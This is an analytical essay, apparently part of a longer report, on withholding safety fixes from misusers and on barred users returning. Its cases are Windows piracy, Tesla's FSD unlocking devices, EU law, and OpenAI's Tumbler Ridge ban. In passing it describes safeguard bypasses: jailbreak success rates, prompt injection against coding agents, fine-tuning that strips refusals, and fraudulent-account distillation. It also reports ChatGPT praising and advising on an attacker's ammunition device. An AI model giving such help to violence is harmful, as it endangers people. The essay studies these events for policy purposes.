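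### Microsoft and unlicensed Windows

In July 2005 Microsoft began to require proof that a copy of Windows was genuine before its user could download most updates, but it exempted security fixes. Galli (2005), in *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies*, asked David Lazar, who ran the programme, why pirates could still get these fixes. Lazar described a trade-off between turning pirates into paying customers and "public health on the Internet".

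The exception did not cover Microsoft's new anti-spyware software, which could have stopped some of the infections Lazar was worried about. Any vendor that promises safety fixes to everyone has to decide what counts as a safety fix, and it will be tempted to include only what it cannot sell.

In *Microsoft Permits Pirated Software to Receive Security Patches*, the security expert Schneier (2005) praised the decision because everyone benefits when all copies are secure. He added that somebody had cracked the new check for pirated copies within 24 hours. Skilled pirates could therefore get the withheld updates, while less skilled ones and people who did not know their copy was pirated went without.

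Many people probably had unlicensed copies without knowing it. A Microsoft lawyer told Galli that this would be true of a substantial share of those with unlicensed new PCs. Microsoft offered victims who filed a report a cheaper licence, or a free genuine copy if they also handed in the counterfeit disc and proved their purchase. A properly licensed computer can also fail the check. Microsoft's *About Genuine Windows* gives the example of a repair technician who reinstalls Windows with a different key.

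For a time, Microsoft also used a much harsher penalty, putting suspected pirate copies into a "reduced functionality" mode that nearly shut the computer down, according to Datamation. This angered people who had genuine copies, or believed they did. With Windows 7, Microsoft switched to periodic reminders. Its policy for Windows 10 and 11 is still to give critical security updates to every copy and reserve many other updates for genuine ones.

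### Conficker and unlicensed copies

Even when a vendor offers a fix to everyone, some people will not install it. Conficker, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next, appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of machines still lacked the patch the following January.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracks Conficker infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. Defenders had taken over the internet addresses that Conficker used to receive orders, so they could log the infected machines that tried to contact those addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the criminals had long since abandoned them.

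The researchers compared each country's peak infection rate, adjusted for its use of vulnerable versions of Windows, with an industry estimate of software piracy. Countries with piracy one standard deviation above the average had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with piracy one standard deviation below it, at the same level of technological development. Piracy and technological development together accounted for 78% of the variation between countries.

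Microsoft's stated policy was to give security patches to unlicensed users, so its case does not show the effect of withholding them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that many pirates had turned off automatic updates because they feared that one would disable their copy. If so, Microsoft's other measures against piracy kept many of these users from getting the free security fixes it offered them. Vendors that use updates to act against misuse also risk leading users to turn updates off and miss safety fixes.

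The link has other limits. The study compared countries, not individual computers, and pirated software sometimes comes with malware already in it. The study also found a link with how high infections peaked, but not with how long they lasted. Infections lasted a long time nearly everywhere, and the median country cleared only 37% of its infected machines in a year.

Patches alone would not have prevented most of the later Conficker infections. Nearly four years after the patch came out, Dark Reading reported Microsoft figures showing that 88% of infected Windows XP machines had caught the worm through weak or stolen passwords and 12% through a software flaw. On Windows Vista and Windows 7, passwords accounted for all infections. But Microsoft's automatic updates also included a tool for removing malware, so people who had turned updates off missed both the tool and the patch.

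An infected machine remains a danger even after its original attacker has gone. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat than Conficker, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6% when they matched the addresses day by day. They conclude that vendors should install security updates by default on all machines, including those with unlicensed software.

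### A rule for withholding

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what share of misusers the threat must deter before withholding a fix does more good than harm. Suppose an average misuser causes harm h with the fix installed and h + D without it, where D includes harm to the misuser and to anyone an attacker reaches through the unpatched product. Suppose also that a share d of misusers stop because of the penalty and then cause no harm.

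If everyone gets the fix, the harm per misuser is h. If the vendor withholds it, the average harm is (1 − d)(h + D), because only those who continue cause any. Withholding therefore reduces harm only if

(1 − d)(h + D) < h, which means that d > D/(h + D).

With h = 2 and D = 3, withholding the fix reduces harm only if more than 60% of misusers stop. If only half of them stop, the other half cause 5 units of harm each. The average is then 2.5 units per misuser, which is more than the 2 units each would have caused with the fix.

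False positives raise the requirement. Suppose the vendor withholds the fix from 1,000 misusers and 100 legitimate users whom it has wrongly flagged, each of whom suffers D. The harm is now 1,000 × (1 − d) × 5 + 100 × 3, compared with 2,000 if everyone had the fix. More than 66% of the misusers must stop. In general, with F wrongly flagged users for every misuser, the condition is

d > (1 + F) × D/(h + D).

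No penalty can meet this condition once F reaches h/D, which is two-thirds in this example. After human review, the hypothetical detector described earlier left about 500 legitimate users and 855 misusers flagged. F is then about 0.58, and 95% of misusers would have to stop to meet the condition. Before review, the detector flagged more than ten legitimate users for every misuser, so withholding the fix could only increase harm.

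Some misusers who leave the vendor's service may continue their misuse with another product. If each of them still causes 1 unit of harm there, total harm falls only if more than 75% of misusers leave the vendor's service.

The vendor could also use other penalties. Suppose it left the fix in place but suspended a feature, and this persuaded 30% of misusers to stop. Average harm would then be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and withholding the fix would do better only if it stopped more than 72% of them. This comparison is fairer than one with doing nothing, because a vendor that can refuse an update can usually suspend something as well.

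No one seems to have published a measurement of d for withheld safety fixes. It is probably low, because most people do not look forward to security patches and many postpone them. It is also hard to estimate D, which grows with the number of people left unpatched. Without good evidence on both d and D, a vendor should assume that withholding a protective fix will do harm.

The result reverses for capability upgrades, where D can be negative. Suppose a misuser would cause 5 units of harm with a more capable version and 2 with the old one, so h is 5 and D is −3. Withholding the upgrade prevents 3 units of harm per misuser even if nobody changes their behaviour. Vendors can therefore justify giving the strongest AI models only to approved customers.

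Many releases contain both safety fixes and new abilities. Suppose a misuser can cause 5 units of harm with the old version, and a new release includes a fix that would remove 3 units and an ability that would add 4. The misuser would cause 6 units of harm with the whole release and 5 without it, so withholding the release helps slightly. If the vendor sends only the fix, the harm falls to 2 units.

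### Tesla and the unlocking devices

In early 2026, Tesla owners in countries that had not approved Full Self-Driving were buying small devices that unlocked it. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes modules that cost about €500 and plug into the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic systems. The modules could make the car behave as if it were in a country where the feature was allowed. Many of the owners had already paid for Full Self-Driving and had waited years for approval.

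South Korea has the best official record. On 31 March 2026 the transport ministry announced that Tesla Korea had found a software vulnerability connected with the devices and reported it as a cybersecurity threat, according to DigitalToday. The ministry warned that unauthorised activation was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. Only cars built in the United States may use the feature there. The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports that these made up 4,292 of the country's 180,684 registered Teslas.

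In October, Seoul police referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving* reports that some suspects had exchanged advice on hiding the activation from the car's logs. Schock's *Schwarzfahrer* (2026) reports that no crashes are known to have resulted. This is weak evidence of safety, because nobody has published how far these cars drove with the feature on.

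In a message quoted by both Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) and Carscoops, Tesla told owners that the car had detected an unauthorised device and that the company had disabled some driver-assistance functions for safety reasons. Teslarati's longer version adds that an update was coming: "Once you install the update, some features may be enabled again."

Other details come mainly from owners' reports. Owners in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey said Tesla had remotely disabled Full Self-Driving, and some in China received notices of permanent bans even though they had paid for the feature. A widely repeated figure of more than 100,000 modified cars in China has no clear source.

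There is even less evidence about updates. In June, BASENOR's *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026) reported that people who had used the devices could no longer get new versions of Full Self-Driving. In August, BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reported that some had the feature back. BASENOR sells car accessories, and each report relied on one X post by the same Tesla enthusiast. Tesla had not commented on the reinstatements, so they may have been an amnesty, a correction of mistaken bans or a software error.

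Disabling the feature is easy to defend under the rule. Tesla was removing an ability that regulators had not approved for those roads, which reduces the danger even if the owner feels no remorse. Refusing new versions, if it happened, is harder to judge. An old version does no harm on a car where the feature is off, but if an owner keeps the device working, the car drives on public roads with outdated software. BASENOR notes that the June version reacted 20% faster, and faster reactions make a driving system safer as well as more capable.

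Offering an update, as Tesla's message did, was a better approach because it gave owners a reason to accept new software. But an owner who expects the next update to block the device has a reason to avoid it, as some pirates avoided Windows updates, and would then miss any safety fixes in the same package. Tesla Korea issued updates to block the devices, but industry officials told The Investor that these had limited effect.

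Tesla also threatened to withhold repairs. Its Korean branch said it might refuse service as soon as it detected a modification, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Korea and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation* (2026). Electrek quotes a warning that Tesla could refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage. It may be reasonable to make such an owner pay for a new touchscreen, but faulty brakes endanger everyone nearby, so Tesla should still be willing to repair them, at the owner's expense if necessary.

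### Sending the fix to everyone

Tesla took the opposite approach with the recall that tightened Autopilot's attention monitoring. It sent the update free to all affected cars, including those of the worst drivers. Those drivers most needed the update but had the least reason to want it, because it restrained them.

NHTSA's quarterly figures show how quickly the update spread through the 2,031,220 recalled cars.

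| Report submitted | Cars fixed | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

By comparison, only two-thirds of Windows machines had the Conficker patch a few months after its release. Cars and office computers differ in many ways, and NHTSA's total can include cars that needed no fix. Still, the recall shows that a vendor with a direct connection to its products can reach nearly all of them if it charges nothing and sets no conditions. But 23,728 cars had not received the fix after two years. A vendor that also excluded everyone with a strike on their record would deliberately add to that number, and would be excluding the drivers most likely to need the fix.

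A vendor can go further and require the fix, for example by blocking a product from its servers, or keeping one risky feature off, until the owner updates. The misuser then loses something they value and can get it back only by making the product safer. The vendor can thus penalize misuse without withholding the fix. It should give warning, though, since an update can break a customer's other systems.

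### Hosted models, installed agents and open weights

A vendor that hosts an AI model rarely has a good reason to leave anyone with outdated safeguards. Many safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can add them to an old model without replacing it. In Anthropic's 2025 test of one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, attempts to get around a Claude model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the added checks and 4.4% with them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a commercial example of safeguards being separate from the model, since they are the same model with different safeguards.

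Safeguards can improve a lot between versions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that its experts took about 40 times as long to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse as for a model released six months earlier. The institute still got round the safeguards of every system it tested. If a vendor moved a suspected misuser to an older model and left that model's original safeguards in place, the misuser might lose some capabilities but find the rest easier to abuse. Whether total harm rose or fell would depend on how much less the older model could do.

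A vendor that sends flagged requests to a weaker model should run its current checks on that model too. It should also retire old versions whose safeguards it no longer maintains. If the misuse is serious enough, the vendor can close the user's account, which leaves them no version of the model to attack or abuse on that service.

An installed agent is more like Windows because it runs partly on the customer's computer, where it can often read files, use passwords and run commands. In 2025, security researchers repeatedly found flaws in programming agents that let attackers make them carry out instructions hidden in a document or web page. A customer who has misused such an agent may also hold other people's data, so D could be large and fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong.

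Most of these agents need a hosted model to do anything useful, so the vendor can send the security fix to every installed copy and deal with misusers by cutting off their access to the model. It can also refuse connections from copies that lack the fix. The vendor has less power over an agent that runs entirely on the customer's machine, but withholding the fix would do little to make up for that.

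The developer of an open-weight model can't withhold a safety fix from misusers without withholding it from everyone. If it publishes a safer version, misusers will keep whichever copy refuses least. Researchers have also repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can remove most of a model's refusals. The safer version mainly helps people who want to use the model responsibly, including companies that build products on it, and the developer has no reason to keep it from them.

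An open-weight developer must decide before releasing a capability upgrade whether the new abilities are acceptable in anyone's hands, because it cannot reverse the decision later.

### What EU law allows

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will make it much harder for vendors to withhold security fixes. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. It must distribute security updates without delay and free of charge, unless it has agreed otherwise with a business customer about a tailor-made product. A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

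The Act contains no exception for customers who have broken the terms of use. It does not clearly settle whether a manufacturer owes updates to someone with a pirated copy, but a licensed customer who misuses the product seems to have a strong claim to them. The Act still lets the manufacturer refuse to provide new abilities. However, the manufacturer must send security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, which makes it harder to argue that it could not give a misuser the security updates without the new functions.

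A software manufacturer may limit its fixes to the newest version if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying extra to adapt their equipment. A manufacturer that bars some customers from the newest version probably cannot rely on this provision for them, so it would have to keep patching the version they have.

The Act generally does not cover services that customers use only online, though it can cover the hosted part of an installed product if the product needs that part to work. It also does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. Cars have their own rules, which require manufacturers to watch for cyberattacks and vulnerabilities and to respond within a reasonable time. These rules concern the manufacturer's processes and do not give each owner an explicit right to a particular update.

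Consumers have further protection under two EU directives from 2019, one on goods and one on digital content and services. The supplier must provide the updates, including security updates, that keep a product in line with the contract. The supplier is not liable for defects that result only from a missing update if it offered the update and explained the consequences of not installing it, but the consumer did not install it within a reasonable time. The directives give no similar protection to a supplier that refuses to provide an update. A supplier may still be able to end the contract over serious misuse if national law permits it.

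A robot maker would have to take particular care. If Boston Dynamics revoked a Spot robot's licence, for example, the robot might lose its firmware updates some time before it stopped working. If the robot was first sold in the EU after the Act's main duties begin, the company could probably still let the licence lapse, but it should keep sending security fixes for as long as the robot can operate.

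## How barred users come back, and what slows them

Banning someone from a hosted AI model closes their account, but most barred users need only another way to log in, and they may be able to open a new account within minutes. A lapsed licence, by contrast, disables a particular robot no matter who operates it. Owners of connected devices usually have to alter the equipment to restore a lost feature, as some Tesla owners did with unlocking devices.

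### Routes back

The simplest way back is to register again. When OpenAI bans a user, it may close the account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A vendor can look for returning users by comparing new accounts with closed ones, for example by their payment details or patterns of use. But families share computers and colleagues share company cards, so a vendor that treats every match as evasion will bar some people for what a relative or colleague did.

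Some people who register again after a ban did nothing wrong. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, support staff acknowledged that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts. One customer, notified on 5 June 2026, had already appealed and received an automated rejection. A wrongly banned customer who opens a new account to keep working looks like an evader, so a vendor should check that the original ban was right before it penalises the return. Identity checks make a second account harder to open, but they also shut out people without accepted documents.

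A barred user may instead borrow a friend's login or use a stolen one. Vendors can require more secure logins and watch for sudden changes in how someone uses an account. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects a break-in. This stops the thief but also locks out the owner, and an owner whose habits have changed could be flagged too. A permanent ban would be the wrong response to a stolen login, because it would punish the victim while the thief moved on to another account. A friend who knowingly lends an account risks losing it, so a warning or a short suspension may deter them.

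Resellers buy access, sometimes through accounts in false names, and sell it on. The vendor sees only the reseller's account, where a barred user's requests are mixed with everyone else's. The vendor can forbid resale and investigate accounts with unusually heavy or varied use. If it closes the reseller's account, all the customers lose access, including those who thought the business was legitimate. Separate identifiers for end users would let the vendor bar one customer without cutting off the rest, but would also let it track people who never chose to deal with it.

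A barred user can also switch to a competitor. The original vendor can't prevent this, but it can tell other vendors what it has learned. Sharing names is risky. If one vendor wrongly flags a penetration tester and the rest ban them too, the tester could lose access to every leading model in a day. Sharing descriptions of how the misuse worked does much less harm to individuals, but it won't tell a vendor that one of its new customers was just banned elsewhere.

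Open-weight models are the hardest route to close because nobody can withdraw them after release. Developers can leave out dangerous abilities beforehand or keep the weights private, but either choice also affects legitimate users, such as researchers who study the weights and firms that must keep data on their own machines.

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of a banned user returning came before a mass killing. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account belonging to a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not inform the police. Its vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met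 its threshold (O'Leary, 2026).

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Courthouse News reports that people now suing OpenAI claim about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and advised contacting the police, but the company's leaders rejected their advice.

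On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public, and then reported the account to the police.

OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who come back after a ban, including a ban for violence. It has not explained publicly why the system missed this account, and it declined to answer questions on the subject for Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Threat assessment specialists told the magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans.

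One of the lawsuits argues that the June measure was hardly a ban. It alleges that OpenAI only deactivated one account, and that the company's own help pages explained how to register again straight away. MLex's *OpenAI should be liable for school shooting, victims claim in US complaint* (2026) summarises the allegation more strongly, as a claim that OpenAI told the attacker how to return.

Some independent evidence supports the point about the instructions. In *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, a customer quoted a standard reply from OpenAI that suggested signing up again, in wording plainly meant for people who had deleted their own accounts. An earlier version of an OpenAI help page also treated deleted and deactivated accounts together, while OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* now separates them. The lawsuit blames a desire for growth,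 but careless customer-service writing could explain the advice equally well. In either case, a company that bars someone as dangerous should not send them the same instructions it sends to customers who left by choice.

### Promises and lawsuits

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, promised four changes:

- OpenAI would keep revising its criteria for referring users to the police, with advice from the Canadian government and outside experts.
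- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to help in their own area.
- OpenAI would improve its detection of people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous, and would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

The company had relaxed its criteria for referral some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. That is a significant admission, although the company made it knowing what the user went on to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

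The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March (Fortune, 2026). Seven suits followed in a US federal court in San Francisco in April. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the families' two main claims: that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the user, and that its GPT-4o model was defective because it elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. OpenAI replied that it had "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

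People who had been at the school filed thirty more suits in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators who wanted to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon also said that the investigators report to him and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

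David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued OpenAI, Moon reported later that month (*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

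By November OpenAI faced 41 suits and was asking the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT had a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

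OpenAI has also resisted disclosing its records. In October it asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December the federal judge in California refused to keep all the attacker's chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that Mother Jones had already published some exchanges. In one, ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device the attacker had made and later gave advice on improving it. The full logs may show what the ban interrupted and what continued on the second account.

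### When a ban leaves the danger in place

A ban removes only the model's contribution to the harm. That contribution may be most of the harm when someone uses a chatbot to write spam, but someone planning to attack a school may need the model very little. After the ban, they still have the grievance and perhaps the weapons, and the vendor can no longer see what they are thinking about. If the vendor does not also report them, the danger remains and nobody able to intervene knows what the vendor knows.

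It is hard to say how much a report would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. The authorities had dealt with the attacker several times and apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. They knew about her mental health but apparently not about the conversations OpenAI had flagged. Knowing about those conversations might have led them to look for guns in the house, or it might have changed nothing. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear.

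OpenAI's emphasis on imminence was poorly suited to this case because the killings came almost eight months after the ban. Even an accurate judgement in June that no attack was imminent would have missed a danger that was still developing. OpenAI's April 2026 policy is more flexible about the evidence but still describes referring users when there is an "imminent and credible risk". A vendor could set a lower threshold for asking outside specialists to assess a person than for calling the police.

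Reporting every violent conversation to the police would also do harm. Suppose a vendor bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users would go on to attack someone. If the vendor reported them all, the police would investigate 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. If reviewers could narrow the list to 200 accounts that included eight of the ten, the police would investigate 24 harmless people for each dangerous one, and two attackers would go unreported. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis, and people who expect their chats to reach the police may stop asking for help.

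Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws requiring companies to report, and Eby has called for a single national threshold. Goldman worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. A common threshold would keep companies from deciding whether to report based on concern for their reputations, but legislators would have to specify how strong the evidence must be. A vendor penalized only for failing to report would send the police almost everything.

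Vendors can also alert people other than the police. In July 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents whose account is linked to their child's if it bans the child over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A parent can lock away a gun or call a doctor on evidence too weak for a police referral. But parents get no notice if the accounts aren't linked, and a teenager hiding a plan has good reason not to link them. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, but someone planning violence is unlikely to name one.

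Sometimes the person who most needs to know about misuse is its target. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Closing an account stops new reports but does not retract those already sent. If the vendor can identify the victim, a warning may help them more than the ban.

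A vendor that bans someone over violence should decide at the same time whether to report them, search for their other accounts and keep the evidence. If the person returns, the vendor should reconsider any decision not to report, because someone who evades a ban to continue the same conversations is more worrying than someone who stops. OpenAI could not do this in the Tumbler Ridge case because it did not know the user had returned.

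### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Large organisations can plan for bans. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and the companies could use its answers to train their own models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on the CCP the same month.

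Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the accounts may therefore have looked ordinary on their own, and an investigator would have had to notice what they had in common. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Closing one of those accounts would reduce the network's capacity by less than 0.01%. The vendor cannot take back answers a copier has already collected, so a ban after the copying is done achieves very little.

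Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it said the networks had exploited most often. Much of the burden of those checks falls on genuine students and small firms.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers in many countries do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but this defence does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts or OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which restrict using their models' outputs to build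 competitors.

It is also unclear how much the copying has helped. An official told Reuters that the US government considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Criminals also buy resold access. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. Potential victims can probably do more against such attacks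 by securing their systems than AI vendors can by closing accounts.

### An illustrative model of repeated returns

A simple model can help a vendor decide whether to work on finding misusers faster or on keeping them from returning. Suppose the vendor detects the misuse and closes each account after T days, and the user returns with probability r after each ban. The user always has a first account, has a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of accounts is therefore 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), and the expected days of misuse are T/(1 − r).

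| Case | T (days) | r | Expected bans per person | Expected days of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| Detection twice as fast | 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| Return half as likely | 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Both | 5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 8 |

Halving the return rate, r, reduces expected misuse more than halving the detection time, T, when r is above two-thirds. Below that, faster detection helps more because fewer barred users return. If r is 0.2, for example, halving T cuts expected misuse from 12.5 days to about 6, while halving r cuts it to about 11.

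Users differ greatly in their persistence, and an average can hide this. Suppose a vendor bans 100 people, of whom 90 have a 10% chance of returning after each ban and ten have a 95% chance. With T at 10 days, the 90 casual misusers account for about 1,000 days of misuse and the ten persistent ones for about 2,000. The expected return rate for the group after the first ban is 18.5%. A vendor that used this rate for everyone in the formula would predict about 1,230 days of misuse instead of 3,000.

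The example supports prioritizing the most persistent and dangerous people, as O'Leary promised to do, instead of making everyone prove who they are. It also shows that the number of bans is a poor guide to the number of people barred. These 100 people would receive about 300 bans, with 200 going to the ten who keep coming back.

The model assumes that the vendor eventually detects every account, which OpenAI did not do in the Tumbler Ridge case. It also keeps T the same for each return, but a user may learn what gave them away and last longer the next time, or the vendor may learn to recognise them sooner. The model also counts every day of misuse equally. That is reasonable for spam, but someone planning a single attack may need only one useful conversation.

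### Displacement and delay

A barred user who never returns may have moved to another product. If s is the share of barred users who move, and k is the harm they do there as a fraction of the harm they did before, the ban prevents a share 1 − sk of the harm. For example, if 70% move and do 60% as much harm because the other product is less useful to them, the ban prevents 58% of the harm. For spammers, who can get adequate text from almost any model, k may be close to 1. If 90% of them moved, the ban would then prevent only about 10% of the harm.

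Displacement therefore weakens a ban most when the misuse needs no special model ability. If only one vendor's model can find a certain kind of software flaw, k is small until a competitor or an open-weight developer catches up. No one seems to have published a good estimate of either s or k for barred users of AI models.

The limited evidence comes from individual investigations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The person had also asked it to help edit status reports on other covert operations, from which OpenAI concluded that the wider effort was large, well funded and sustained. Such an organisation can work without any one model, so barring this person would probably have inconvenienced it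 without much reducing what it could do. OpenAI would also have lost a source of information about the operation, which is a reason to investigate fully before closing such an account.

Delaying a misuser can be worthwhile even if they are certain to come back. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days with a model to build a tool that exploits a newly discovered flaw, and the vendor bans them after 10. If they need 30 days to get back in, they finish on day 50 instead of day 20. If a patch reaches most computers by day 40, the tool will be nearly useless by the time it is finished. The same delay would achieve little against an attacker who had saved their work and could finish it with an open-weight model.

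Delay can also help when the danger comes from a passing crisis. Research on suicide prevention has repeatedly found that making a lethal method harder to reach saves lives, because many crises are short and many people do not switch to another method. A suspension might similarly interrupt someone seeking help to commit an impulsive act of violence. It is much less likely to stop someone who has been planning for months, and in that case the vendor should use the delay to decide whether to alert someone else.

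## Notice, reasons, appeals and refunds

Suspending accounts can delay attackers, but a wrongly flagged customer loses time, and perhaps work and money. That customer needs to learn what happened, answer the accusation and recover what they lost. Even people who broke the rules can fairly expect a penalty that fits what they did.

Courts, employers and licensing bodies have dealt with this problem for a long time. The procedures they regard as fair usually include:

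- rules that people can find and understand before they break them
- notice of the penalty, in advance if that is safe
- reasons specific enough to answer
- a penalty in proportion to the harm and to the strength of the evidence
- review by a person who did not make the original decision
- return of the customer's data, and of money paid for service they will not receive.

A vendor can match its notice and appeals process to how much the user relies on the account, so it need not give every spam account a formal hearing. Someone who loses a free account they opened yesterday needs little more than an email and a form, while a company whose staff work in the product all day needs a named contact and an answer within hours.

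### Rules and notice

AI vendors publish their rules, but some rules are so broad that customers can't tell in advance what would break them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes anyone to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". They also forbid relying on Claude for advice about financial products. A customer who asks Claude which of two pension funds to choose may break the terms without knowing it. Anthropic is unlikely to ban anyone for that question alone, but a rule that so many ordinary customers break gives the company grounds to close a great many accounts.

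Tesla's strike rules are clearer. InsideEVs reported that the owner Tesla suspended in October 2025 could see the exact minute his features would return. The suspension message gave only his "recent driving data" as the reason.

How much notice an AI customer can expect depends partly on where they live. The table compares the consumer terms of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest specialist AI companies, which each have a separate European version. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has a version for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply elsewhere.

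| | Anthropic, general | Anthropic, Europe | OpenAI, general | OpenAI, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
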